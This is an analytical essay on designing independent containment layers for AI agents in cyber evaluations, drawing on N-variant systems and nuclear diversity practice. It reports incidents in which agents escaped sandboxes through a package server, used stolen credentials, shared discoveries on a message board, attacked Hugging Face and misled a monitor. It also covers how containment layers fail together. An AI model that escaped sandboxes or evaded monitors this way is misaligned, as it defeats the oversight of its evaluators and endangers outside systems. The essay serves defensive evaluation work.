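An N-variant system runs two or more automatically altered versions of one program. One component copies every input to all the versions, and a monitor compares their behaviour. The versions behave identically on normal inputs, but at least one must behave differently under certain kinds of attack. When the monitor detects a difference, it stops the system and restarts it in a clean state.

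One of the designs divides up memory addresses so that every address in variant 0 begins with the bit 0 and every address in variant 1 begins with the bit 1. Many attacks depend on sending the program a particular address, but any address the attacker chooses is invalid in one of the variants. That variant crashes, and the monitor holds back any output from the other. A second design puts a tag in front of every instruction and uses a different tag in each variant, so code that an attacker inserts can't have the right tag for both.

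Both variants receive every input, which restores the condition that made the N-version experiments so favourable to diversity. The attacker therefore can't use one input for the first variant and a different input for the second. For the attacks it covers, the design works even if the attacker knows exactly how the variants differ.

The guarantee has limits:

- It applies only to particular kinds of attack. Dividing up addresses doesn't stop attacks that use relative positions in memory. Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, later extended the approach to a class of attacks that corrupt data.
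- It depends on the variants staying in step, on the monitor, and on any operating-system code that the variants share.
- It turns a break-in into an outage at best. This would usually be a good trade for an evaluator, who can stop a test and start again.

Cox and colleagues had trouble keeping the variants separate. Their first prototype ran them on different machines, but harmless differences between the machines caused false alarms, and an attacker could have used such differences to hide an attack. The prototype also raised a web server's average response time from 0.2 to 2.9 milliseconds. They therefore moved the variants and the monitor onto one modified Linux kernel. This kept the variants in step much better, but because everything now depended on that kernel, an agent that could exploit a suitable flaw in it could defeat the arrangement.

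Automatic randomisation is more common and cheaper. An operating system or compiler rearranges each copy of a program, so an attack prepared for one copy is likely to fail on another. ExploitGym's standard defences include one example, random memory addresses. But the protection depends on the arrangement staying secret, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to discover it.

Randomisation also leaves design flaws in place. If a package server forwards requests that it should refuse, it will do so wherever its code sits in memory. In an N-variant version of the server, all the variants would forward the request, so the monitor would detect no disagreement. A separately designed server might refuse it, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that different designs may be better at catching flaws in what a program is meant to do.

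### Do cheap flaws cancel the benefit?

The strongest doubt about diversity in 2026 concerns how much it costs an attacker to find flaws. Garcia and colleagues assumed in a footnote to their 2011 study that breaking each operating system takes significant effort. If an AI agent can find a new flaw in any layer for a few dollars, needing two flaws instead of one hardly matters.

The evidence that costs are falling is good, though some of it comes from companies with something to sell. Anthropic says Mythos Preview, a restricted model, found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, covering every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports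 a test by a company that sells AI security testing, which tried seven publicly available models on a serious flaw in V8. The flaw was out of reach in May, cost $43 to find in July and about $4 in September.

Linux kernel flaws matter more for containment. Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* that OpenAI's system produced 948 working exploits for the kernel in one run, along with a patch for each flaw. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. If a second, unrelated layer cost the same to break, diversity would raise an attacker's cost from about $1,270 to $2,540, which would deter almost no attackers.

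That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. The price is an average over 948 exploits, but an agent needs one that works from inside its container or virtual machine, and many kernel flaws lie in features that a virtual machine or a well-configured container keeps out of reach. But the total also shows how many ways there may be through a single layer, so fixing a few known flaws would leave plenty of others.

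Figures on real attacks are less reassuring than they look. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a researcher who says AI has so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them. But criminals choose flaws they can profit from, and most have easier options, while an agent stuck on an impossible task may try whatever it can reach. The flaws AI finds are also often serious. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of them let an attacker run code remotely, and that the monthly number of all published flaws doubled in 2026. The study behind that report, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), also concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

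A second layer helps less against a better attacker. If an agent defeats each of two independent layers 1% of the time, the second layer makes an escape 100 times rarer. At 10%, it makes an escape ten times rarer, and at 50%, it only halves the chance. At 90%, the agent gets through both layers 81% of the time. A second layer never makes an escape more likely unless it adds a new way out, but if both layers are weak, the containment is still weak.

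An attacker's skill is also a common cause of failure, even when two layers share no code. Suppose nine agents in ten have a 1% chance of defeating each layer, while the tenth has a 50% chance. The average chance per layer is 5.9%, so an evaluator who assumed independence would expect both layers to fail in 0.35% of runs. The true figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the skilled agent. This is the Eckhardt–Lee result with agents in place of inputs. An evaluator should therefore estimate the risk separately for the strongest model rather than average over all the models it tests.

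Even so, each independent layer takes time to defeat, and evaluators control how much time an agent has. Trail of Bits' agent took about six times as long for its last escape from QEMU/KVM as the original ExploitGym experiments allowed per task. A time limit is less useful if one run can pass discoveries to the next, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board. Garcia and colleagues add that someone may fix the first flaw while an attacker looks for the second. That helps only if fixes reach the evaluator's machines quickly.

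AI can also make diversity easier for defenders. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that few organisations vary their software automatically, partly because the changes must come faster than attackers can adapt and few people have the skills. AI agents could generate the variants and schedule the changes. Evaluators would still need to check that the variants differ in useful ways, since AI-written programs often share mistakes.

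The best argument for another layer may be that it gives the defender another chance to notice an attack. Attacks on kernels and hypervisors often go wrong, and Trail of Bits' agent crashed its host more than once. If an attempt on each layer has a 30% chance of setting off an alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 51% with two layers and 66% with three. An alarm helps only if someone stops the run, which OpenAI's staff did not do after the alert of 27 June.

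## How could an evaluator build layers that fail for different reasons?

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI added barriers around agents under test, closed network connections and tightened their monitoring. Their published rules contain much less guidance on how to tell whether two barriers are different enough to count as two. Nuclear engineers have worked on that question since the 1970s, and much of their method applies to cyber evaluations.

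### What evaluators changed after the incidents

On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, it cut off outbound network access for all its research containers. It also required each workload in them to run in a micro-VM, a small virtual machine with few emulated devices. It blocked access to Artifactory, the package server the agents had escaped through, and later removed the server from that environment.

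OpenAI's longer-term plan assumes that agents will sometimes break a layer. High-risk or untrusted code has to run in a virtual machine. Two separate layers restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster's infrastructure. Further controls should prevent a compromised service from changing its own network boundary, as agents did on 19 July with stolen credentials. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

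These changes address most of what failed in July, but high-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service where a specific workflow needs it. Agents misused one such service, WebCache, in May. The plan also calls for independent controls but doesn't explain how to judge independence. If one team writes the list of permitted destinations for both network layers, a wrong entry could open both.

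In August, Anthropic published rules for outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it also follows them internally. By default, a cyber evaluation must run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the interface through which the agent calls its model, and the keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators must check this configuration before every evaluation. They must also run a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of scope.

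Evaluators should also state boundaries in prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, as happened in Irregular's tests, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies. However, the monitor also works from a statement of scope. If evaluators copy a mistake between that statement and the prompt, both layers will permit the same wrong action.

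Anthropic also tells evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents look for other routes when a task is impossible. Doing so would remove a common reason for trying to escape, but a benchmark like ExploitGym would lose some of its hardest tasks.

AISI had built some of the necessary tools before the incidents. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (AISI, 2025) describes three plug-ins for AISI's Inspect software. One uses Docker Compose for small groups of containers, another uses Kubernetes for larger ones, and the third uses Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk tests. A written protocol helps evaluators decide separately how far to restrict the agent's tools, its access to the host and its access to the network. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the model. AISI warns that agents may in future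 try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox.

METR, Apollo Research and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have adopted the sandboxing tools. According to AISI, Apollo gave up its own evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, partly because of the secure sandboxes. Wide adoption spreads a good design, but a flaw in one tool could then affect many evaluators at once. Proxmox runs its virtual machines on QEMU and KVM, so an evaluator who moves from the Docker plug-in to the Proxmox one gets a stronger barrier that still depends on a Linux host.

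AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute could resume most evaluation work by 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing the design of its evaluations.

Government guidance is recent and voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test what the US government now calls super intelligence agents. They include securing the monitors as well as the agents, and verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. The second practice is relevant to OpenAI, which restarted on 7 July with a rebuilt server that had another flaw. Australia's cyber agency has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing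 environments*. The industry is further behind on common rules. Irregular has promised a white paper on best practices, including standards for internet access, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* aims to develop shared approaches to evaluations and mitigations.

### Different jobs, or two layers for the same job?

In July 2026, Red Hat tested a combination of two layers in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*. One was a micro-VM made with Kata Containers. The other was OpenShell, a policy sandbox from NVIDIA that restricts which files, system calls and network addresses an agent can use. Red Hat set up the same coding agent three times, once with each layer alone and once with OpenShell inside the micro-VM, and tried two attacks on each setup. One attack sent private data to an outside server, and the other used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to alter a file that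 a different container could read.

| Attack | Micro-VM only | Policy sandbox only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out private data | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Using a known kernel flaw | Contained | Reached another container | Contained |

The micro-VM gave the agent its own kernel but did not inspect the agent's network traffic. OpenShell checked the traffic but relied on the host's kernel to enforce its rules, so it couldn't stop an attack on that kernel.

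Red Hat sells the micro-VM product and the platform on which it ran both layers, and it chose one attack to suit each layer. The results were predictable from the two designs. Red Hat's staff also ran the data-stealing command themselves instead of waiting for the agent to run it, which is a fair test of the barrier but doesn't show how often an agent would try. Red Hat describes the kernel result as a compromised host, though the test showed only that a change made in one container was visible in another. Red Hat didn't test a flaw in KVM or in OpenShell's own network proxy.

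Combining two layers with different jobs covers more kinds of attack, but each attack in this arrangement still met only one barrier that could stop it. If an agent could exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, OpenShell would probably not protect the host. And because OpenShell ran inside the micro-VM, an agent that took over the kernel there might be able to switch off the network rules. Red Hat acknowledges that a kernel exploit could corrupt a security tool that shares the kernel. An evaluator therefore needs two barriers for each job that matters, especially protecting the host and controlling egress. At least one barrier for each job should be outside the agent's virtual machine.

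The same check reduces the number of layers in a more elaborate design. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven layers around the company's own hacking agents:

- an isolated network that blocks outgoing traffic by default
- a dedicated virtual machine
- containers with system-call filters
- a process sandbox called ward
- checks on the agent's use of tools
- checks on its commands
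- limits on time, spending and computing

CrowdStrike calls its seven layers independent and says that none of its offensive agents has escaped. But on Linux, the containers and ward both rely on the kernel inside the virtual machine, so one kernel flaw could defeat both. The checks on tools and commands cover different channels, and CrowdStrike says that neither backs up the other. An agent with a kernel exploit would face mainly the virtual machine and the network. The design is still sound, and CrowdStrike says it never uses ward alone because a kernel exploit could get past it, but the count of seven overstates the design's strength in this case.

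### What nuclear engineers mean by diversity

A nuclear reactor has several systems that can shut it down or cool it if something goes wrong. When designers began to run these on computers, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried that one software error could disable all of them. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) gave the NRC a way to look for such weaknesses.

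An engineer divides the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures can credibly be expected not to spread to other equipment. The engineer then assumes that a block and every identical block fail at the same time, in the most harmful credible way, and works out which protections remain. After repeating this for each set of blocks, the engineer decides which weaknesses need a remedy.

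The method suits cyber evaluations because it doesn't require anyone to predict the flaw that causes a failure, and nobody can list the zero-days that an agent will find next year. Preckshot considers it hard to defend a claim that two programs on one computer are independent if only the operating system keeps them apart. By that standard, a container and a monitor that run on the same Linux kernel belong to one block.

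Preckshot distinguishes six kinds of diversity. The last column of the table shows how each could apply to a cyber evaluation. These applications are inferences, since the original guidance is about reactors.

| Kind | Example in a reactor | Possible equivalent in a cyber evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analogue and digital equipment | An unplugged network cable behind a software filter |
| Equipment | Computers with different processors | Agent and target on machines with different processors |
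| Functional | Inserting control rods or adding boron, which also slows the reaction | Blocking the agent's traffic or turning off its machine |
| Human | Different people calibrate each set of sensors | Different teams configure the sandbox and the outer firewall |
| Signal | Measuring both pressure and neutrons | Monitoring both network traffic and the model's reasoning |
| Software | Programs with different logic and operating systems | Hypervisors with different code, such as KVM and Hyper-V |

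Preckshot ranks the choices within each kind of diversity. Two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer provide more diversity than the same design from two manufacturers. Suppliers sometimes put their own labels on identical circuit boards, much as two sandbox products can have different names and both run on KVM. For software, changing the programming language is the least effective choice, which fits the later experiments with AI-written programs. For human diversity, using a different company is the most effective choice, but Preckshot warns that a company with little experience may make basic errors.

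Diverse layers also need to be separate. Preckshot assumes that two different systems will fail together if they depend on each other. A Windows hypervisor and a Linux firewall would therefore count as one protection if one stolen password gave an attacker control of both.

Operators of nuclear plants found the 1994 method hard to use because it did not specify how much diversity was enough. Their analyses typically settled on human diversity, the kind that left them least uncertain about the regulator's response. NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) responded with three acceptable combinations, based on a study of nuclear plants and other industries:

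- Strategy A uses fundamentally different technologies. Sizewell in Britain has a computer-based protection system and an analogue backup.
- Strategy B uses different approaches within one technology. Olkiluoto in Finland combines ordinary processors with programmable logic chips.
- Strategy C uses different architectures within one approach, such as two unrelated designs of microprocessor.

Physical disconnection behind a software barrier would be closest to strategy A. A virtual machine behind a filter in separate network hardware would resemble B, and two hypervisors with different code would resemble C. All three strategies also include different design companies, functions and signals, so an evaluator who only used two different hypervisors, with one team and one monitor in charge of both, would fall short even of C.

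The strategies rest on expert judgement and existing practice, not on measured rates of joint failure. NRC also found that aviation, rail and other industries with dangerous equipment used diversity less than nuclear plants did. They relied more on quality, had limits on cost and weight, or accepted some risk. NRC still gives its reviewers guidance on shared design defects in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024). But a reactor doesn't search for flaws in its own protection system, as a model under evaluation might. The nuclear method can help evaluators find what their layers share, but it can't give them the probability of an escape.

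### An example: testing an agent on the Linux kernel

Suppose an evaluator wants to run tasks like ExploitGym's kernel group, with the agent in a Docker container on a Linux server. The same server runs the firewall, the monitor and the harness, and a package server supplies software.

The evaluator begins by listing what the agent will attack or could reach after succeeding. The list starts with the Linux kernel and the namespaces and system-call filters that make up the target's jail. It also includes QEMU and KVM, which are the next barriers for an agent that has taken over the target's kernel, as well as the image store and the controller that resets the target.

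The next step is to strike out every barrier around the agent that depends on something on the list. The Docker container, the firewall and the monitor are all struck out because they depend on the host's Linux kernel. Moving the agent into gVisor, Firecracker or a virtual machine on KVM would not add a fully independent layer, though gVisor and Firecracker expose much less of the host's kernel, as the earlier comparison of isolation technologies showed. In this set-up, every barrier on the server is struck out. Striking out a barrier means not counting on it, though it may still be well worth running.

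#### Choosing the outer layer

An evaluator could run the agent's Linux system in a virtual machine on Hyper-V or ESXi. A Linux kernel exploit would then give the agent control of that virtual machine but not of the host. This is awkward because the target needs its own virtual machine. Running it inside the agent's machine would require nested virtualization, which exposes more of the hypervisor's code. Running the two side by side would be safer, but would require adapting a benchmark that expects QEMU.

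The other option is to use separate computers for the agent, the target and the harness. An agent that broke out of the target's virtual machine would gain a computer with nothing else on it. The security company Straiker does something similar, running one evaluation at a time on each of its Apple computers. Every attempt starts with a new virtual machine, storage and credentials. Straiker keeps the final controls over each computer's network isolation outside that computer. Using Apple hardware would also mean a different processor and usually a host kernel unrelated to Linux, but targets made for Intel or AMD processors would need rebuilding or slow emulation.

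Adding a layer can also weaken containment, because it brings more code, updates and settings to get wrong. A team that knows Linux well may make mistakes running Hyper-V. Suppose agents escape the existing containment in 1% of runs, and a new layer would stop 90% of those escapes, leaving 0.1%. The layer does more harm than good if its management software gives agents another way out that works in more than about 0.9% of runs. The evaluator should therefore keep management software on a network that agents can't reach, and leave out any layer that nobody has time to maintain.

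One very good layer may also be better than two ordinary ones. To use invented figures, if two layers each fail 5% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, the beta-factor model gives a joint failure rate of about 0.7%, which is seven times the rate of a single layer that fails 0.1% of the time. This is the best argument for a small hypervisor or a formally verified kernel such as seL4. But seL4's proof doesn't cover a wrong firewall rule or an unnecessary service. A small, well-checked layer would make a good outer barrier for the host, but the evaluator would still need a separate control over egress.

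#### Moving egress control off the agent's host

That control should run on a device that neither the agent's computer nor the target's can administer, and it should block all outgoing traffic by default. Many firewalls run on Linux, so the evaluator should check which operating system the firewall uses. A firewall based on a BSD system would share fewer known flaws with a Linux target. Ideally, a different team would configure the firewall.

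The evaluator can then remove most reasons to open the firewall. A read-only disk can hold the packages that the agent needs, so there is no package server to attack. If the harness runs on its own computer and sends commands to the agent's computer, as Inspect does, the agent's computer needs no outside connection, even to reach the model. If the agent software has to call the model from inside the sandbox, a relay can permit only that connection and add the key itself, as CrowdStrike's proxy does. But agents can reach the relay and the relay can reach the outside, much like OpenAI's package server, so it should do as little as possible.

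*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that several experts think the most capable models may even need air-gapped tests, with no connection to any outside network. The model itself would then have to run inside the closed environment. A developer can arrange this, but outside evaluators often can access a model only through its interface.

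Strict isolation also makes tests less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate how much a model could help them. This argument is strong when the test covers a whole attack campaign, which may involve researching a company or finding leaked passwords. It is weaker for a kernel test, where the agent mainly needs source code, documentation and tools that the evaluator can copy in beforehand.

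Anthropic will consider internet access for a pre-release model after working with the evaluator to see whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope. An evaluator who needs to run some tests with internet access and others involving kernel exploits could use separate infrastructure for each, so that an agent practising kernel exploits never shares infrastructure with an open internet connection.

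The table separates the parts of this design that organisations have already adopted from those that rest on inference.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine around high-risk code | Practice at OpenAI and CrowdStrike |
| No internet by default, and keys outside the sandbox | Anthropic's rules |
| Harness outside the sandbox | Practice in AISI's Inspect |
| Network control outside the agent's machine | Practice at OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Straiker |
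| Assuming that all copies of a component fail together | Nuclear practice; an inference for evaluations |
| Hypervisor unrelated to Linux for a Linux target | Inference from diversity research and past hypervisor flaws |
| Firewall from another operating-system family | Inference from counts of shared flaws |
| Separate teams for the sandbox and the firewall | Nuclear practice; an inference for evaluations |
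| Separate computers for agent and target | Inference, though Straiker gives each evaluation its own computer |

#### What the layers would still share

The harness is now the most important shared component. It can send commands to both the agent's computer and the target's, and it must read whatever they return. An agent that took over the harness might escape through the harness's connection to the model, so the harness needs its own egress restrictions. It should also treat everything from the agent as untrusted data.

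The two computers may also start from images that one team built with one set of tools. A compromised image could affect both before the test began, and changing the hypervisor would not prevent this. Building the images in advance and checking them against a record kept elsewhere would help. Straiker uses fixed versions of its images and verifies them before each run.

It is harder to make people independent of each other. Two teams can configure two barriers and still rely on one manager's belief that a test is low-risk, or on one document that lists the wrong addresses. Irregular intends to write down each test's set-up and assumptions and agree on them with its customers. This should prevent misunderstandings like the one with Anthropic, but it also means that everyone may rely on the same document. At least one person should check the actual network without relying on that document.

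Finally, the evaluator needs a way to stop the test that doesn't depend on systems an agent may have taken over. The NRC requires a reactor's main control room to have manual controls, independent of the safety computers, for critical safety functions. The simplest equivalent for an evaluator is a switch that cuts the power or the network from outside. OpenAI is developing software to halt evaluations across the company, which will be faster than a switch when thousands of agents are running. But if that software sends its commands through a cluster the agents have compromised, someone may still have to cut the power or the network by hand.

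## How could anyone check that the layers are independent?

Testing each layer separately can't show how often the layers fail together. If agents defeat a sandbox in 1% of attempts and a firewall in 1% of attempts, they might defeat both in anywhere from 0% to 1% of attempts.

The missing number is the chance that layer B fails once layer A has failed:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A has failed)

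If the layers were independent, the last term would be 1% here. In the beta-factor model with β = 10%, it would be about 10.8%. An evaluator can study the design for reasons the term might be high, then try to measure it.

### Finding shared causes on paper

An inventory of shared dependencies lists each layer's software and versions, the services and passwords it relies on, the people who configure it, and what they believe about the rest of the environment. Anything that appears under two layers is a possible common cause of failure. In OpenAI's environment, Artifactory would have appeared under both the separation between runs and the barrier to the internet.

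An inventory contains only what the people who wrote it believe. Anthropic and Irregular would both have written "no internet access" for the tests that did have it. Each entry should therefore include who checked it, how and when.

Fault-tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1962 for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, turns such a list into a diagram. The analyst starts from the event to be prevented and works backwards through its possible causes. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough. The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, combinations of failures that are just enough to cause the event.

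Suppose the event is an agent reaching the internet. Two firewalls in series use the same list of permitted addresses. The agent can also reach a package server that has its own internet connection. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Minimal cut set | Chance |
|---|---|
| Separate flaws in both firewalls | 1% × 1% = 0.01% |
| A wrong entry in the shared address list | 0.2% |
| A flaw in the package server | 0.5% |

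The total is about 0.71%, and the pair of separate flaws contributes less than a fiftieth of it. Adding a third firewall with the same address list would therefore barely reduce the total. Nobody knows the real probability of a zero-day in a package server, but the analyst can still see that two of the three cut sets each consist of a single failure and should be removed first.

### How much a clean record proves

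An evaluator could instead run the whole system many times and count escapes. If runs are independent and each has probability p of an escape, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n, so no escapes in 3,000 runs would put the rate below about 0.1%.

Even a low escape rate matters because evaluators run agents many times. At one escape in 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape over 10,000 runs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows how much risk can't be ruled out after different numbers of runs without an escape.

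| Clean test runs | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of an escape in 10,000 further runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1% |

To be 95% confident that a series of evaluations has less than a 5% chance of an escape, an evaluator would need about 58 test runs without an escape for every real run. Few evaluators could run that many, and the model would probably be out of date before they finished.

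### Testing what remains after one layer falls

It is much cheaper to assume that one layer has already fallen and test the next. Suppose 300 clean tests put the failure rate of layer A below 1%. The evaluator then starts another 300 runs from the position an agent would have after defeating A, and B holds every time. Multiplying the two limits puts the rate of joint failure below one in 10,000, after 600 runs instead of 30,000. (Confidence in the combined result is at least 90%, not 95%, because either limit could be wrong.)

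The evaluator should repeat this for each layer. These starting positions are inferences from the incidents of 2026, not an established test plan.

| What has failed | Where the agent starts | What should still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Administrator of the virtual machine | Hypervisor and outside network controls |
| Hypervisor | Administrator of the host | Firewall and monitor on other machines |
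| Package server | Administrator of that server | Limits on what the server can reach |
| Network configuration | Connected to an imitation internet | Monitor that ends the run |

OpenAI had an unplanned test of this kind on 9 July. Its network controls stopped an agent with root access, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, the package server. A planned test from the same starting position might have found that route, but only if the testers had let the agent attack Artifactory.

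If testers start every agent past one layer to test the next, the average result may make the next layer look stronger than it is. The agents that defeat a layer in practice are likely to be the most skilled or persistent ones, and they will have learned something about the system on the way. Testers should therefore use the strongest model available and give it the information a successful attacker would have.

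Anthropic has applied the same idea to the model's own restraint. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help with the task. A hardened outer sandbox protects real systems. Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes, built with Linux namespaces, Docker, gVisor and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

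Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without reasonable justification in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5. Stating the sandbox's rules in the prompt cut the rate of reaching outside by 68% to 96%. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses and added auto mode, which checks an agent's commands before they run. With all three measures, unjustified use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

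These results help show what happens after a sandbox fails, but the zeros should be read as cautiously as any clean record. If each model faced 1,700 independent scenarios, a rate of up to about 0.18% would still be plausible. If the outcome depended mainly on which of the 26 sandboxes the model was in, the upper limit would be closer to 11%. Real incidents were also harder to stop. Anthropic found that auto mode would have blocked two of the three it reported in July. According to 杨, Anthropic says the measures can't replace a properly configured and patched sandbox.

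### Asking models to break out

Since August, Anthropic has asked outside evaluators to let the model under test attack the sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally the test takes place inside a second sandbox. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends testing at length.

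An offline test should find many mistakes that a checklist would miss. But if the model stops after getting through one layer, the test doesn't show whether the next layer would have held. Evaluators could find out by starting a new supervised test from the position the model reached, with another barrier outside. An offline test can't reveal whether someone will leave the internet connected during the real evaluation, so Anthropic's separate rule about verifying the configuration before every evaluation is still necessary.

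A single thorough test soon goes out of date. OpenAI says gaps often appear through human error or several unrelated changes over days or weeks. Its existing security teams carried out the initial assessments, and it is developing more autonomous, continuous testing that uses its own models to examine research environments, including supporting services and configuration as well as individual controls. It is also adding tripwires (decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them) and automated probes that check whether controls still work.

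OpenAI published some results in October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes large-scale attacks by the company's strongest models on its strengthened containment. It groups the findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. The virtual machine escapes go further than anything in OpenAI's public account of July, which reports no break through a hypervisor. The findings also support testing the environment as a whole, since a test of the virtual machine alone would not have covered the other two categories.

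Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, and it now asks pre-release models to try to escape its virtualization software. Its August account gives no success rate for those attempts. Anthropic did publish a clean result from a search of recent internal evaluations, but the models in those evaluations were mostly doing other tasks, so the result is weaker evidence about the barrier than a failed attempt by a model that was trying to get through it.

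### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand tests

The calculation for clean records assumes independent runs, but runs usually share a model and a set-up. If the model lacks knowledge of a technique, it probably won't use it in any run. If the set-up has no open connection, repeating the test there provides no evidence about the next set-up, where someone may have left one open.

Statisticians have a rough correction for results that come in groups:

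effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose an evaluator makes n = 3,000 runs, with m = 100 on each of 30 set-ups, and the correlation between runs on the same set-up is ρ = 0.5. Those runs give only about as much information as 59 independent runs. If no run ends in an escape, the evaluator can then conclude that the escape rate is below about 5%, whereas 3,000 independent runs would have put it below about 0.1%. Adding set-ups would help far more than adding runs on the existing ones.

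Correlation also changes what an average escape rate means. Suppose one set-up in 100 lets agents escape in 1% of runs and the others never do. The average is still one escape in 10,000 runs. But an evaluator who uses a single set-up for 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of having the bad one, and roughly 100 agents will escape if so. This is a good argument for Anthropic's rule, because 300 escape attempts on the bad set-up beforehand would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem.

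Stored files can make later runs more dangerous than earlier ones. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through their message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Suppose an escape requires three discoveries, and an agent has a 1% chance of making each one in a run. Without shared notes, an agent makes all three in one run out of a million, so 10,000 runs carry about a 1% risk of escape. If each agent can start from what earlier ones found, the group needs only about 300 runs on average. Evaluators therefore can't use a clean record from before agents shared notes to predict what happens afterwards.

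Short runs are also a poor guide to how a model will behave in long ones. OpenAI found that the longer its agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. Pre-engagement tests should therefore give the model at least as much time and computing power as the real evaluation.

### When the checks share a blind spot

AI models now help to write containment software, review its configuration, attack it and monitor the runs inside it. If one model family does all of this, a gap in its knowledge could affect every step. Programs written by different models also tend to fail together, so using a second company's model helps less than it would if their failures were independent.

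The circularity matters least when the model acts as the attacker. A sandbox has to hold the particular model under test, and that model probably can't exploit a flaw it can't find. The argument weakens when the real evaluation has many more runs than the test, and it doesn't apply to the next, stronger model. It also assumes the model tries its best to escape when asked.

Using the same model family as a reviewer or monitor is harder to defend, because a reviewer is useful only if it detects what the other model missed or concealed. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and the company's first review, which relied on an AI agent's search, missed some transcripts. A later, wider search began with simple signs that don't depend on a model's interpretation, such as public internet addresses.

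Outside testers don't necessarily make a check independent. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would help test its defences using OpenAI's own models. The researchers bring different experience and may ask the models better questions, but they would be more independent if they also used other tools. People can also override a check that works. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use.

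Another difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested. 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra voiced this suspicion in 41.1% of samples, up from 27.7% for the previous generation. In an evaluation of a DeepSeek model, the rate was 77% to 95% in tests with an obvious safety conflict and 25% to 67% when the tasks looked like ordinary engineering or research.

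This is less of a problem for tests of whether a model can escape, since the testers tell it to try, but it is a serious problem for tests of whether it would escape unasked. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks the environment isn't real. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real systems. For containment, it is safer to assume that the model will try to escape and measure only whether it succeeds.

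### What evaluators could publish

An estimate of how often layers share a cause of failure doesn't require the details of any attack. Evaluators could publish:

- the number of runs, distinct set-ups and models, with the time and computing allowed
- the number of runs that defeated each layer, and whether the next layer then held
- the component, service or assumption behind each failure, and which other layers relied on it
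- whether runs shared logins, storage or notes

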